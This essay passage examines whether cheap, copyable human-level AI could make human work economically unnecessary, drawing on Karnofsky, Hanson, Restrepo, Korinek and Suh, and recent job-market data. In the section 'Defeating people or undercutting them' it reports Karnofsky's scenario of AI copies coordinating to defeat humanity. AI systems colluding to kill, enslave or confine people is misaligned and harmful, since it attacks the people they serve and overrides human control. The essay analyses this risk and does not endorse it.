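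Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate. Using Cotra's figure and changing nothing else reduces the number of copies to about 32 million, less than 1% of the working-age population. Karnofsky's training run is also about ten times larger than Cotra's central estimate of what developers could afford in 2036. In 2021 a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so a run that size would have cost $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's annual output. Karnofsky's scenario therefore needs much cheaper computing, much larger budgets or both.

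Running a copy for an hour at 10¹⁴ operations a second would take 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would cost about $3.60 at 2021 prices. Spreading the $10 trillion over a year's work by all the copies would add another $3.60 an hour. Even at those prices, a copy would cost $7.20 an hour, less than most professionals in rich countries.

The formula also implies that if human-level AI needs more training than expected, it will arrive later, but its developer will have more hardware and can run more copies from the start. Karnofsky therefore says that a date later than 2036 would only make his numbers larger.

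### The same sum with current figures

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced xAI's model Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Denain and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 takes between 100 billion and 600 billion operations to produce each token. The table below combines Grok 4's training figure with a figure of 300 billion operations per token for GPT-5. It also assumes that the hardware does as much useful arithmetic when running a model as when training one, which overstates how many tokens it could produce.

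The result also depends on how many tokens equal a second of human work. The middle column uses the human thinking speed of about 8 tokens a second. The last column uses 28 to 278 tokens a second, based on how many tokens GPT-5 needed for an hour of human programming.

| | Karnofsky (2022) | Current figures, by thinking speed | Current figures, by programming task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations to train | 10³⁰ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
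| Operations per copy per second | 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹² to 8 × 10¹³ |
| Copies running for a year | 317 million | 6 million | 0.2 to 2 million |

At human thinking speed, a current model takes 40 times less computing to run than Karnofsky assumed. But it also took 2,000 times less to train, so the same formula gives 50 times fewer copies. A bigger model doesn't necessarily allow more copies. Vladimir Nesov estimates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that the largest models of 2026 took 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations to train and use 1.3 trillion parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, for each token. At two operations per parameter, the computing used for training could run about 2 million copies at human thinking speed.

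The formula now understates the possible population, because companies own far more hardware than a single training run needs. The chips that OpenAI used to run its models in 2025 could do about 10²⁵ operations a day, so in 50 days they could do as many as it took to train Grok 4. Denain and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks at a rate equivalent to 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day, that output equals the work of about 80 million digital workers. A second method, based on programming tasks, gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods, they estimate 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

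Those 7 million workers needed the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total at more than 15 million. If all of them ran a model like GPT-5 as efficiently as OpenAI does, with none used for training or research, there would be about 220 million digital workers. Estimating from OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute gives a lower figure. OpenAI used 10–15% of that compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and devoted about 44% of its own computing to running models. If all the world's AI compute ran models instead, there would be between 110 and 160 million digital workers.

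These totals are at least as uncertain as the original figure of 7 million, so they could easily be ten times too high or too low. They are also going out of date. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and that its capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold.

Hardware for a population roughly the size of Karnofsky's therefore seems to exist about ten years before his date. But it can't yet run the AI he describes, because the digital workers in these estimates can do only some of what a skilled person can. A training run as large as his is also still some way off. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate they would reach 10³⁰ operations around 2030, but Nesov expects only 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031.

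Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a similar population with greater abilities. He expects that the hardware used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027. A million copies working 50 times as fast as people would do about as much work as that country. But Amodei defines these systems as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, so he isn't describing merely human-level AI. The speeds he expects are also higher than current models' four- to sevenfold advantage over people.

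### Could anyone use that many workers?

Having enough hardware doesn't mean that anyone could put hundreds of millions of new workers to use within a year. Suppose an insurance company suddenly gets a thousand extra analysts. Someone has to decide what each of them does, in what order, and who checks the work. Customers and regulators also still expect the company to give consistent answers. A million drones watching a city would be easier to manage because they would all be doing the same job. Many of the analysts' ideas would also need factories, trials and official approval before they earned any money.

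Karnofsky's scenario also leaves out politics. Governments that expected a rival to build human-level AI would compete for chips, and some might take over the research. The first few hundred million copies might then work on weapons, surveillance or better AI instead of ordinary jobs. The first country to build it might have only a year or two before others caught up. This would make it more likely that a few people would end up controlling the AI.

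These are good reasons to doubt that the world would change within a year of human-level AI appearing, but weaker reasons to think that people will stay necessary. Instead of hiring a thousand analysts at once, the insurer can hand over claims handling this year and pricing the next, and AI can take on some of the managing as well. Spreading the change over fifteen years instead of one may only delay the point at which people are no longer needed.

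Physical work, such as plumbing, could take longer still to automate, because copying an AI doesn't also produce a robot body for it. But much other work, such as accounting, doesn't need a body. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates the effect of automating only the tasks that people can do remotely. In its most conservative scenario the economy doubles in size, and in a more optimistic one, which its author thinks is more likely, it grows more than tenfold. Many people could still have jobs in such an economy, and their wages might even rise for a time. Amodei adds that AI could also do physical work by operating existing machines, and could speed up the design of better robots.

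Copies also share their blind spots. Suppose a bridge design has a dangerous flaw, and a competent engineer has a 10% chance of missing it. If three engineers check the design and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the flaw is one in a thousand. If three copies of the same model check it and have the same blind spot, the chance could still be close to one in ten. So a million copies may be worth much less than a million different people when the work depends on catching mistakes. Employers could reduce the problem by using models from several companies, although models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. They might also accept the extra mistakes because the work costs so much less.

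For now, the uneven abilities of AI models matter more than any of this. Denain and colleagues stress that their 7 million digital workers couldn't do the jobs of 7 million people, because there are many tasks that AI can't do however much computing it uses. None of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own work in November 2026 met the standard it expects of its staff.

A shortage of chips could also keep people in work. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run models of a fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens seemed to be growing about tenfold. If that continues, large models will become more expensive to use, and their owners will save them for the most valuable work, such as programming, so people could keep other jobs for longer. More efficient models reduce this effect, since a small model can often do next year what only a large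 one can do now.

### Defeating people or undercutting them

Karnofsky uses his estimate to argue that human-level AI could defeat humanity if it tried, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly confine everyone. He doesn't argue in that post that AI would want to. He asks readers to imagine a vast and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, and says we should be just as worried about a similar number of AIs.

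Now suppose the people on that planet wish us no harm. They offer to do any desk job on Earth for a dollar an hour, day or night, and they work as well as we do. No government would call this an attack, and most companies would welcome it. But within some years, very little office work on Earth would depend on the people who live here.

Obsolescence needs only this second kind of population, which is much easier to bring about. The AIs would have to share a goal and act on it together to defeat humanity, but they could undercut people if each copy just did its own job more cheaply than a person would. The size of the population matters less too. AIs fighting humanity would need enough copies to win, while a single copy is enough to replace a translator, however many others exist.

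Some people hope that if many companies and governments have AI, none of them will be able to dominate the rest. Karnofsky replies that this wouldn't help if the AIs joined forces against us. If AI instead only undercuts people, spreading it among many owners could make things worse by intensifying competition.

Karnofsky worries much more about AI defeating humanity than about mass unemployment and unrest. He accepts that the latter are real concerns, but writes that if they were the biggest ones, he would probably still be working on poverty in low-income countries. Amodei takes the peaceful case more seriously. One of the five dangers he lists is that the country of geniuses "simply participates peacefully in the global economy" and still causes mass unemployment or concentrates wealth in very few hands.

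### Hanson's world of copied minds

*The Age of Em*, a 2016 book by the economist Robin Hanson, gives the fullest account of a world run by human-level minds. An em, short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Hanson assumes that engineers learn to scan and run brains before they can build human-level AI in any other way. Ems are therefore human-level, and their advantages over us come from being software.

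Hanson then applies ordinary economics to them. Since anyone can copy an em cheaply, employers copy the best workers, and most ems descend from fewer than a thousand people. Competition between copies pushes their wages down to about what it costs to run them. Typical ems think roughly a thousand times as fast as we do. Many exist only to do a single task and then end or retire. Ems live in a few dense cities full of computer hardware, and their economy doubles about every month.

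Ordinary people can't compete with workers like these, so they all have to retire. They live away from the em cities and play little part in what happens there. But they start out owning most of the world's capital, and their investments grow with the em economy. As a group they become very rich, even as their share of total wealth shrinks. Anyone without investments, insurance, family help or charity could starve. So even without a war, the owners suffer relative disempowerment and the rest suffer absolute disempowerment.

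Developers have since made much more progress with language models than with scanning brains, so Hanson's route to human-level minds looks unlikely to come first. Some of his details depend on that route, such as ems that fall in love and remember childhoods, but his reasoning about work requires only minds that are as capable as ours and cheap to copy.

Hanson expects the age of em to last only a year or two on an ordinary calendar before something else replaces it, which may be the least reassuring part of the book for people hoping to live off their investments. A typical em would experience that as a thousand years or more, long enough for many generations of institutions to come and go. The retired humans would have to trust that their property rights would survive all those changes.

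## Would human work stop mattering to the economy?

In Hanson's scenario, all humans retire because copied minds will do any job for about what it costs to run them. With ordinary AI, millions of employers would have to replace workers one job at a time, and few would see this as a decision about humanity's future.

The economy now depends mostly on people's work and spending. Kulveit and colleagues point out that pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US output for over a century, and that consumer spending is about 70%. Most consumers get their money by working, so if employers stopped needing people, many would also lose their influence as customers unless someone gave them an income.

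### Why employers would hand over the work

Competition is the most obvious reason. Suppose two supermarket chains use AI to decide what to order. One lets the AI place its orders at once, and the other has a manager approve each order the next morning. If the AI is usually right, the cautious chain ends up with emptier shelves and more spoiled food. It will drop the approvals or lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to apply to choosing investments and suppliers, so firms would hand over decisions as well as routine work.

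AI is also easier to scale up than human labor. A chain that opens 50 more branches can copy its ordering software instead of training 50 more managers.

Employers also face lighter rules when they use AI. They have to pay a human worker the minimum wage, meet safety standards and contribute to social security, but hardly any such rules apply to AI. Suppose an employee and an AI service each cost $50,000 a year, and payroll charges add $8,000 for the employee. The employer saves $8,000 by choosing the AI, even if it is no better at the job. A government could tax AI to remove the difference, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that regulators will keep up with the technology.

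Employers and workers may also stop investing in human skill before AI can replace it. A law firm typically loses money on its trainees for a few years and makes it back once they are experienced. If the partners expect AI to do experienced lawyers' work in five years, they have no reason to train anyone. School leavers who expect the same will avoid law. That will leave fewer good lawyers, which gives the firm another reason to use AI. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, thinks this has started. In BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*, he says employers see no reason to invest in new graduates because they expect AI to do many of the jobs soon.

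Most of these incentives applied to earlier machines too. Looms and tractors weren't subject to income tax, and competition forced firms to buy them, yet people found other work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. AI can increasingly do both. The incentives explain why employers would use AI wherever it is cheaper, but they don't show whether any important work would be left for people.

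### An economy in which computers can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to wages and growth if computers could do all valuable work. Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, starts from two premises.

One is that engineers develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Restrepo defines as knowing how to do every valuable kind of work with computers. Each kind of work then takes a finite amount of compute, though that amount may be enormous. This definition is broader than human-level AI because it includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines. It also includes work that seems to need a person. Restrepo asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best therapists in the world, knew you perfectly and never got tired.

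The other premise is that the world's compute keeps growing without limit. He puts today's total at about 10²¹ operations a second and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

The amount of any kind of work that gets done is then

work = human labour + compute / α

where α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of human labour. AGI makes α finite for every job, but it doesn't make automating every job worthwhile. If α is very high, it may be better to leave the job to people and use the compute for something else.

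Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must increase for the economy to keep growing, and its price rises without limit if it doesn't. His examples include producing food and energy, advancing science and defending the country. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount, at a reasonable price, while everything else grows. He suggests this includes crafts, hospitality, customer support, judging court cases and perhaps his own profession, though he admits that the boundary depends on what people want in future.

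In Jones's model of research, a few slow human tasks could hold back everything else. Restrepo concludes that, given enough compute, no human task can do that forever. Suppose only people ran the power grid. Because the number of people is limited, the amount of grid work couldn't keep growing. Either the economy would stop growing, despite all the unused compute, or grid work would become more and more expensive. Once human grid work cost more than the compute needed to replace it, someone would use the compute. So AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, and only supplementary work can remain entirely human.

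### Why comparative advantage doesn't prevent this

The idea that human work could stop mattering to the economy seems to contradict David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend operating. By the same reasoning, even if AI were better than people at everything, it should do the work where its advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people.

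In the slides for *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo imagines AI making bread and people making wine. As compute grows, AI makes more bread, but the amount of wine stays the same. People soon have far more bread than they want and would pay almost anything for another bottle of wine. It then makes sense to use some compute for wine, even if AI is much worse at making wine than bread. This is consistent with Ricardo's principle. In his example of two countries trading two goods, only one country has to specialise. If the other is vast, it makes both goods and sets their relative prices.

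Comparative advantage still determines what work people do, and they still gain from trade. But it doesn't reserve any essential work for them, so the economy could replace anything they threatened to withhold.

### What a worker would be worth

A made-up example shows what happens to wages. Suppose 100 people live on meals of one loaf and one bottle of wine, and each can make one loaf or one bottle a day. Computers need 1 unit of compute to make a loaf and 10 to make a bottle, so a meal takes 11. Without computers, 50 people bake and 50 make wine, which gives 50 meals a day.

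Once there are more than 100 units of compute, everyone makes wine, because each bottle saves 10 units of compute and each loaf saves only 1. The 100 people together are worth as much as 1,000 units of compute, so

meals = (compute + 1,000) / 11

| Units of compute | Meals a day | Meals earned per worker | People's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 182 | 0.91 | 50% |
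| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 9,182 | 0.91 | 1% |

In an economy like today's, better machines usually make workers more valuable, because the machines need people to do the rest of the job. In Restrepo's formula, the contributions of compute and people are added together, so more compute raises output without making a worker's labor worth any more. He proves that the economy ends up this way regardless of how its kinds of work originally combined, provided that doubling all the inputs doubles the output.

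Wages don't fall to zero, because compute is never free. A worker who saves 10 units of compute is worth what those units could produce elsewhere, which is 0.91 of a meal, and no employer will pay more than that, however rich the economy gets. People in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise employers would replace them. They may keep their jobs, but their pay can't grow as fast as the economy.

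The last column also shows how much output the economy would lose if everyone stopped working. It would lose half with 1,000 units of compute, which would make a general strike a disaster, but only 1% with 100,000 units. Restrepo's title refers to this small loss. He writes that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed," whereas the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today.

The workers in the example are better off than before, and Restrepo argues that this would be true in general. Suppose a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way. They would produce as much as they did before AGI. If that were more than they contribute outside the zone, moving would raise total output, but competitive markets already allocate work to maximize output. So workers as a group must earn at least as much outside the zone as they would inside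 it, though particular workers could earn less.

Wages could even keep growing if AI also did scientific research. In Restrepo's extended model, better technology would raise wages by making both people and compute more productive. But output would grow faster than wages because the economy would also be adding compute. People's share of output would therefore still tend to zero, a clear case of relative disempowerment.

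### How quickly could the labour share fall?

The labour share is the part of national income paid for human work. In Restrepo's model, once AI does all the bottleneck work, the share can't be higher than

human compute / (total compute + human compute)

where human compute is the amount of computing it would take to replace everyone's work. The number of operations a human brain performs gives a rough idea of this. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ a second. At the lower figure, 8 billion people are worth 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second, which is 80,000 times his figure of 10²¹ for the world's computers.

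If the world's compute doubled every year, it would catch up with people's computing power after about 16 years, since 2¹⁶ is about 65,000. The limit on the labour share would then be one half. For that limit to fall to 1%, computers would need 99 times as much computing power as people, which would take about 7 more years.

The figure of 10²¹ is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts the world's AI computing capacity at 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the total is about 2 × 10²². With yearly doubling, the limit would fall to one half after 12 years instead of 16, and to 1% after about 19. But Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months. If the total doubled at that pace too, the limit would reach one half in about 2035 and 1% in about 2040.

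These dates are not forecasts, because the formula applies only once AI can do all the bottleneck work, which it can't do today. Until then, the limit gives no information about actual wages. At present the limit would be over 99.9%, while the actual US labour share is about 60%.

The brain figure is also a guess at how much compute it would take to replace a person. If compute doubles every nine months, a figure of 10¹⁸ operations a second would make each date five years later. At the 10¹⁴ that Karnofsky assumed, the limit would reach one half in about four years. Because compute grows exponentially, even a hundredfold error moves the dates by only a few years. Whether AI learns to do all the work and whether compute can keep growing at this pace matter more.

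Most of the income that doesn't go to workers would go to whoever owns the compute. According to Epoch AI, five companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### A gradual change or an abrupt one

How the economy gets there depends on what is scarce. If AI can already do most jobs but there isn't enough compute, employers first automate the work that needs the least compute. Suppose a bookkeeper enters invoices, prepares tax returns and advises clients. AI takes over the invoices first, and bookkeepers' pay falls for a time while they move to the other two tasks. Then pay recovers until the tax returns become worth automating. In Restrepo's model of this path, individual workers' pay falls at times, but total wages rise throughout.

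If compute is plentiful but engineers are still working out how to automate each job, the change is abrupt, because every firm adopts a new method as soon as it arrives. Workers who can move to another task may gain or lose. But once AI can do the last task a group of workers can do, their pay drops immediately to the cost of the compute that replaces them. Until then, they may earn a great deal, because only they can do work that everyone needs.

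In *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (2026), the journalist Nick Lichtenberg compares this to the building trades. Construction workers on data centres earn about $81,800 a year on average, 32% more than those on other projects. That fits the model, though any building boom would raise builders' pay.

The change will probably be a mix of abrupt and gradual, as both Restrepo and his discussants expect. An abrupt change would hurt more people, but they would know what had happened to them. A gradual change would give workers more time to adjust, and they might never see a reason to protest.

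### What the model leaves out

In *Discussion*, a response to the chapter, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute can replace every kind of human work. People watch sport because they care about human struggle, and no amount of computing turns a machine into a human athlete. But they show that the economy could grow without limit even if AI never learned to do such work, as long as it could do enough of the rest. Restrepo adds in his slides that human performers would have to compete with AI entertainment, and that even a priceless art form would make only a few people rich.

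Thompson and colleagues point out what may be the more serious problem, that people spend a growing share of their income on things like healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer. Restrepo's assumption about doubling inputs rules this out. If rich people insisted on human nurses and teachers, spending on human work could grow along with the economy. That would protect many jobs, but only if the people who wanted human nurses and teachers could pay for them. If a few owners of compute received nearly all the income, they could not plausibly employ everyone else in these jobs.

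Thompson and colleagues also question whether workers would gain. Restrepo proves that workers would earn more under full automation than in an economy with no automation, but today's workers already use many machines, so they could lose by moving from partial to full automation.

Restrepo's argument about a zone without AI also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources. Such a zone would need land and energy too, and data centres would compete for both. Restrepo accepts that wages alone could then fall, but says the total of wages and income from land would still rise. Tenants receive no income from land, so they could still end up poorer. Kulveit and colleagues see this as one way relative disempowerment could become absolute, with demand from AI pushing up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities, even though the economy is producing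 more than ever.

Finally, Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing so quickly. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. AI companies have made up for this by buying far more chips. According to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), companies worldwide will invest more than $1 trillion in AI this year. Doubling compute twelve more times at today's prices would raise that to about $4,000 trillion a year, roughly 40 times what the world now produces. So the dates for the labour share hold only if computing becomes much cheaper, or the economy much larger, along the way.

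Some of their other evidence is now dated. They noted that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of learning unfamiliar rules, was 16%, against 62% for the average person, despite an enormous increase in spending per task. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. They also cite a study of AI systems that interpret images, which found that employing people would still make economic sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Epoch AI's figures for language models show costs falling about 13-fold a year. Cost can delay automation for a long time, but so far it has done little to delay the automation of work done in words and code.

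### Wages that rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine what happens before machines can do everything. They split human work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing each requires. As technology improves, machines can do harder tasks.

Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. Machines raise output, which makes the tasks that only people can do more valuable. But workers who lose their old tasks crowd into the remaining ones, which makes each worker less valuable. At first the gain is larger, but later so many workers compete for so few tasks that wages fall. Investment in computers, robots and other capital pushes wages up again, because it makes workers scarce compared with machines. So the outcome depends on how fast investment grows compared with automation.

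In one of their examples, there are ten units of capital for every worker, and the tasks depend heavily on each other. Wages rise to nearly seven times their starting level by the time machines can do a little over 80% of tasks. They then fall by about 85%, and are back where they started by the time machines can do 91% of tasks, even though only people can still do the other 9%.

This helps explain why Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. He compares wages at the end of the process with wages at the beginning, and in this example they are the same. Workers near the peak could lose far more than that comparison shows.

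Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. In the first, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and wages rise indefinitely. In the second, machines can do everything within 20 years, and wages rise a little, then collapse before full automation. In the third, full automation takes only five years, and wages collapse after about three. In the fourth, automation advances in a burst, then progresses slowly through a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse at first but recover after about nine years, once investment has caught up.

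Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, to the first scenario, wages peak after about 10 years even though automation is no faster. After 25 years, workers are no longer scarce. Society could protect wages by reserving enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, or by slowing automation. Slowing automation would mean giving up a growing part of what the economy could have produced.

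These simulations use assumed numbers, so the shape of the curve matters more than the dates. If wages can rise strongly until shortly before they collapse, a good labour market is poor evidence that people will stay necessary.

### What the job market shows so far

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, another research group, reported that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers are "not hiring" these workers, rather than laying them off. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while in the wider economy it had hardly changed.

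This looks like the falling investment in human skill that Kulveit and colleagues expected, but AI may not be the main cause. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) points out that white-collar sectors started losing jobs long before AI was good enough to threaten many of them. The estimate of 1.5 million also assumes that the old trend would have continued without AI, which nobody can check.

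Comparing workers within the same occupation gives somewhat better evidence. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, describes a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of occupations that AI could affect, such as software development and customer service. Since 2022, employment in these occupations had fallen markedly among young workers but held steady or grown among older ones. A general slump in those occupations should have hurt both groups, though firms often cut back on beginners first. Deciding which occupations to count is also hard. Brookings notes that measures of AI's potential and its actual use often disagree. Some clerical jobs, for example, score high on potential but low on actual use.

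Layoffs have been less dramatic. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg explains that this leaves out jobs that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include some layoffs that would have happened anyway, since a company may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. The monthly numbers vary widely. The firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas separately counted 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October.

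AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, though Lichtenberg notes that this work ends when the buildings are finished. Larger job losses may come later, because companies have tended to delay layoffs from automation until recessions, as Lichtenberg reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026).

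Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. About 25% of US workplaces use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg cites. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that this share had stopped growing. Many firms apparently haven't worked out how to make money from AI, so they may still feel little pressure to copy competitors that have.

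Other forecasters expect plenty of work for years. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) think the US could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, although about 11 million workers may have to change occupation. Only about one in seven of those workers could switch with little or no retraining.

None of this settles whether people will become obsolete. The figures cover what employers did with the AI of the past few years, while Restrepo's model is about AI that can do everything. Even a large fall in office work wouldn't make people obsolete if the workers moved to other jobs that the economy depended on. Strong employment wouldn't rule out obsolescence either, since in both models wages can rise for years before it happens.

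A lasting fall in the labour share while output grew would be better evidence, especially if displaced workers' pay didn't recover after they changed jobs. It would also help to know how much a firm loses when its staff stop work. Software companies are among the heaviest users of AI, but METR's review of AI-written code suggests that in early 2026 they still needed people to check it, so a strike by those people would have disrupted the companies' work very quickly.

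## If people still own the wealth, do they keep control?

A landlord who has never had a job can still have plenty of influence. So even if labour's share of income fell almost to zero, people might keep control of the economy simply by owning it.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues against Kulveit and colleagues that people would still receive the economy's income if AIs did all the work. Income goes either to workers or to owners, so if nobody pays the AIs, all of it goes to the owners, who are human. The owners don't have to be clever investors, because a superhuman AI can invest for them.

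Davidson also considers what would happen if AIs did earn wages. Competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, as in Hanson's world of copied minds, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people.

For example, suppose a company replaces its 1,000 employees with AI and saves $60 million a year. That money used to go to the employees, and now it goes to the shareholders. People still own all of it, but the employees may not own any shares. Davidson accepts this and expects a small fraction of people to own nearly everything that matters. He says the economics points strongly to a concentration of power among humans, but not to all humans losing it.

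### Why wealth could concentrate

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless something like a war, a spendthrift heir or heavy taxation interrupts it. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

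In the past, production needed both workers and machines, so as the rich bought more equipment, each extra piece earned less and workers became more valuable. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. Each owner can earn more by digging another, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone else benefits. They cite a review of 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital has not easily replaced labour in the US.

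Full automation would remove this correction, because owners could keep adding robots without running short of workers. The owners' share of income would rise towards 100%, as in Restrepo's model.

Ownership is already very unequal. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of the public shares held by households in 2023. The next 9% owned 39%, and the poorer half owned 1%. Much of what poorer people own is housing, which wouldn't gain much from automation, because a cheap house near Kansas City doesn't help anyone make chips and the very rich won't want to buy it.

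Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In America it is about 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that under full automation the income figure might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest income figure ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

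After that, people's relative wealth might stop changing. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises the argument. Nobody could get rich by working or starting a business, because AI would do both better. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate and each person's share of the total would stay the same.

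Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening, because some people will save more than others and large investors can buy into companies that small ones can't. Great fortunes have often ended when the founder died and the heirs spent the money. Owners who live much longer, or who leave their money in trusts that their heirs can't break, could keep their fortunes intact. A family that spent its capital could never earn it back by working. Poor countries would face a similar problem. They have been catching up by combining imported machines with cheap labour, but that labour would no longer give them an advantage.

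### Albrecht's objections

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), published on Economic Forces, the economist Brian Albrecht agrees that AI could raise capital's share of income. But he says Trammell and Patel jump from a rising share to a share of 100%, which requires much stronger assumptions.

Machines wear out and go out of date, so investors must keep buying new ones just to maintain the stock. They will add to it only if the next machine earns enough to cover its loss in value and give them the return they want. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and investors want a 3% return, the next machine must earn at least 33% of its value a year. Capital can grow without limit only if this stays true however many machines already exist. If returns fall below that level, perhaps because land runs short, capital stops growing. Capital might then receive 70% or 80% of income, and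 workers would get the rest.

This is a good reason not to treat a labour share of zero as inevitable. An economy that still paid workers a fifth of its income would presumably suffer if they all stopped work. But the point about obsolescence is weaker than it looks, because a chip goes out of date when the next one does more for the same money. The amount of computing could therefore keep growing and replacing people even if the total value of the world's computers stopped growing.

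Albrecht also objects to the remedy. Trammell and Patel say a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Suppose savers want 4% a year after tax. If the government takes half of their returns, an investment has to earn 8% before tax, so nobody builds machines that would earn 5%, 6% or 7%. While workers still need machines to be productive, having fewer machines lowers wages. Making the tax global would stop investors from avoiding it by moving their money abroad, but they could still save less.

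Trammell and Patel admit that the tax would slow growth and that countries would find it hard to agree on it. At an interest rate of 5%, investors who put all their new money into a low-tax country would need about a decade to have twice as much there as in a high-tax one. At 100%, they would need a year at most. Albrecht's argument about wages matters most during the transition, because once wages are a tiny part of income, the tax can't reduce them much further. Unfortunately, the transition is also when workers have the most power to demand such a tax.

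### Can ordinary people buy in?

If most income comes from owning things, people could try to own a bit of everything through an index fund, but even with excellent advice from AI, they could only buy shares that the law lets them buy. In a comment on Davidson's post, David Duvenaud pointed out that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

It has become easier for ordinary people to own part of an AI company. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). It set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for ordinary investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Index funds should eventually give many pension savers a stake as well (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*).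 OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but said it might wait, because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

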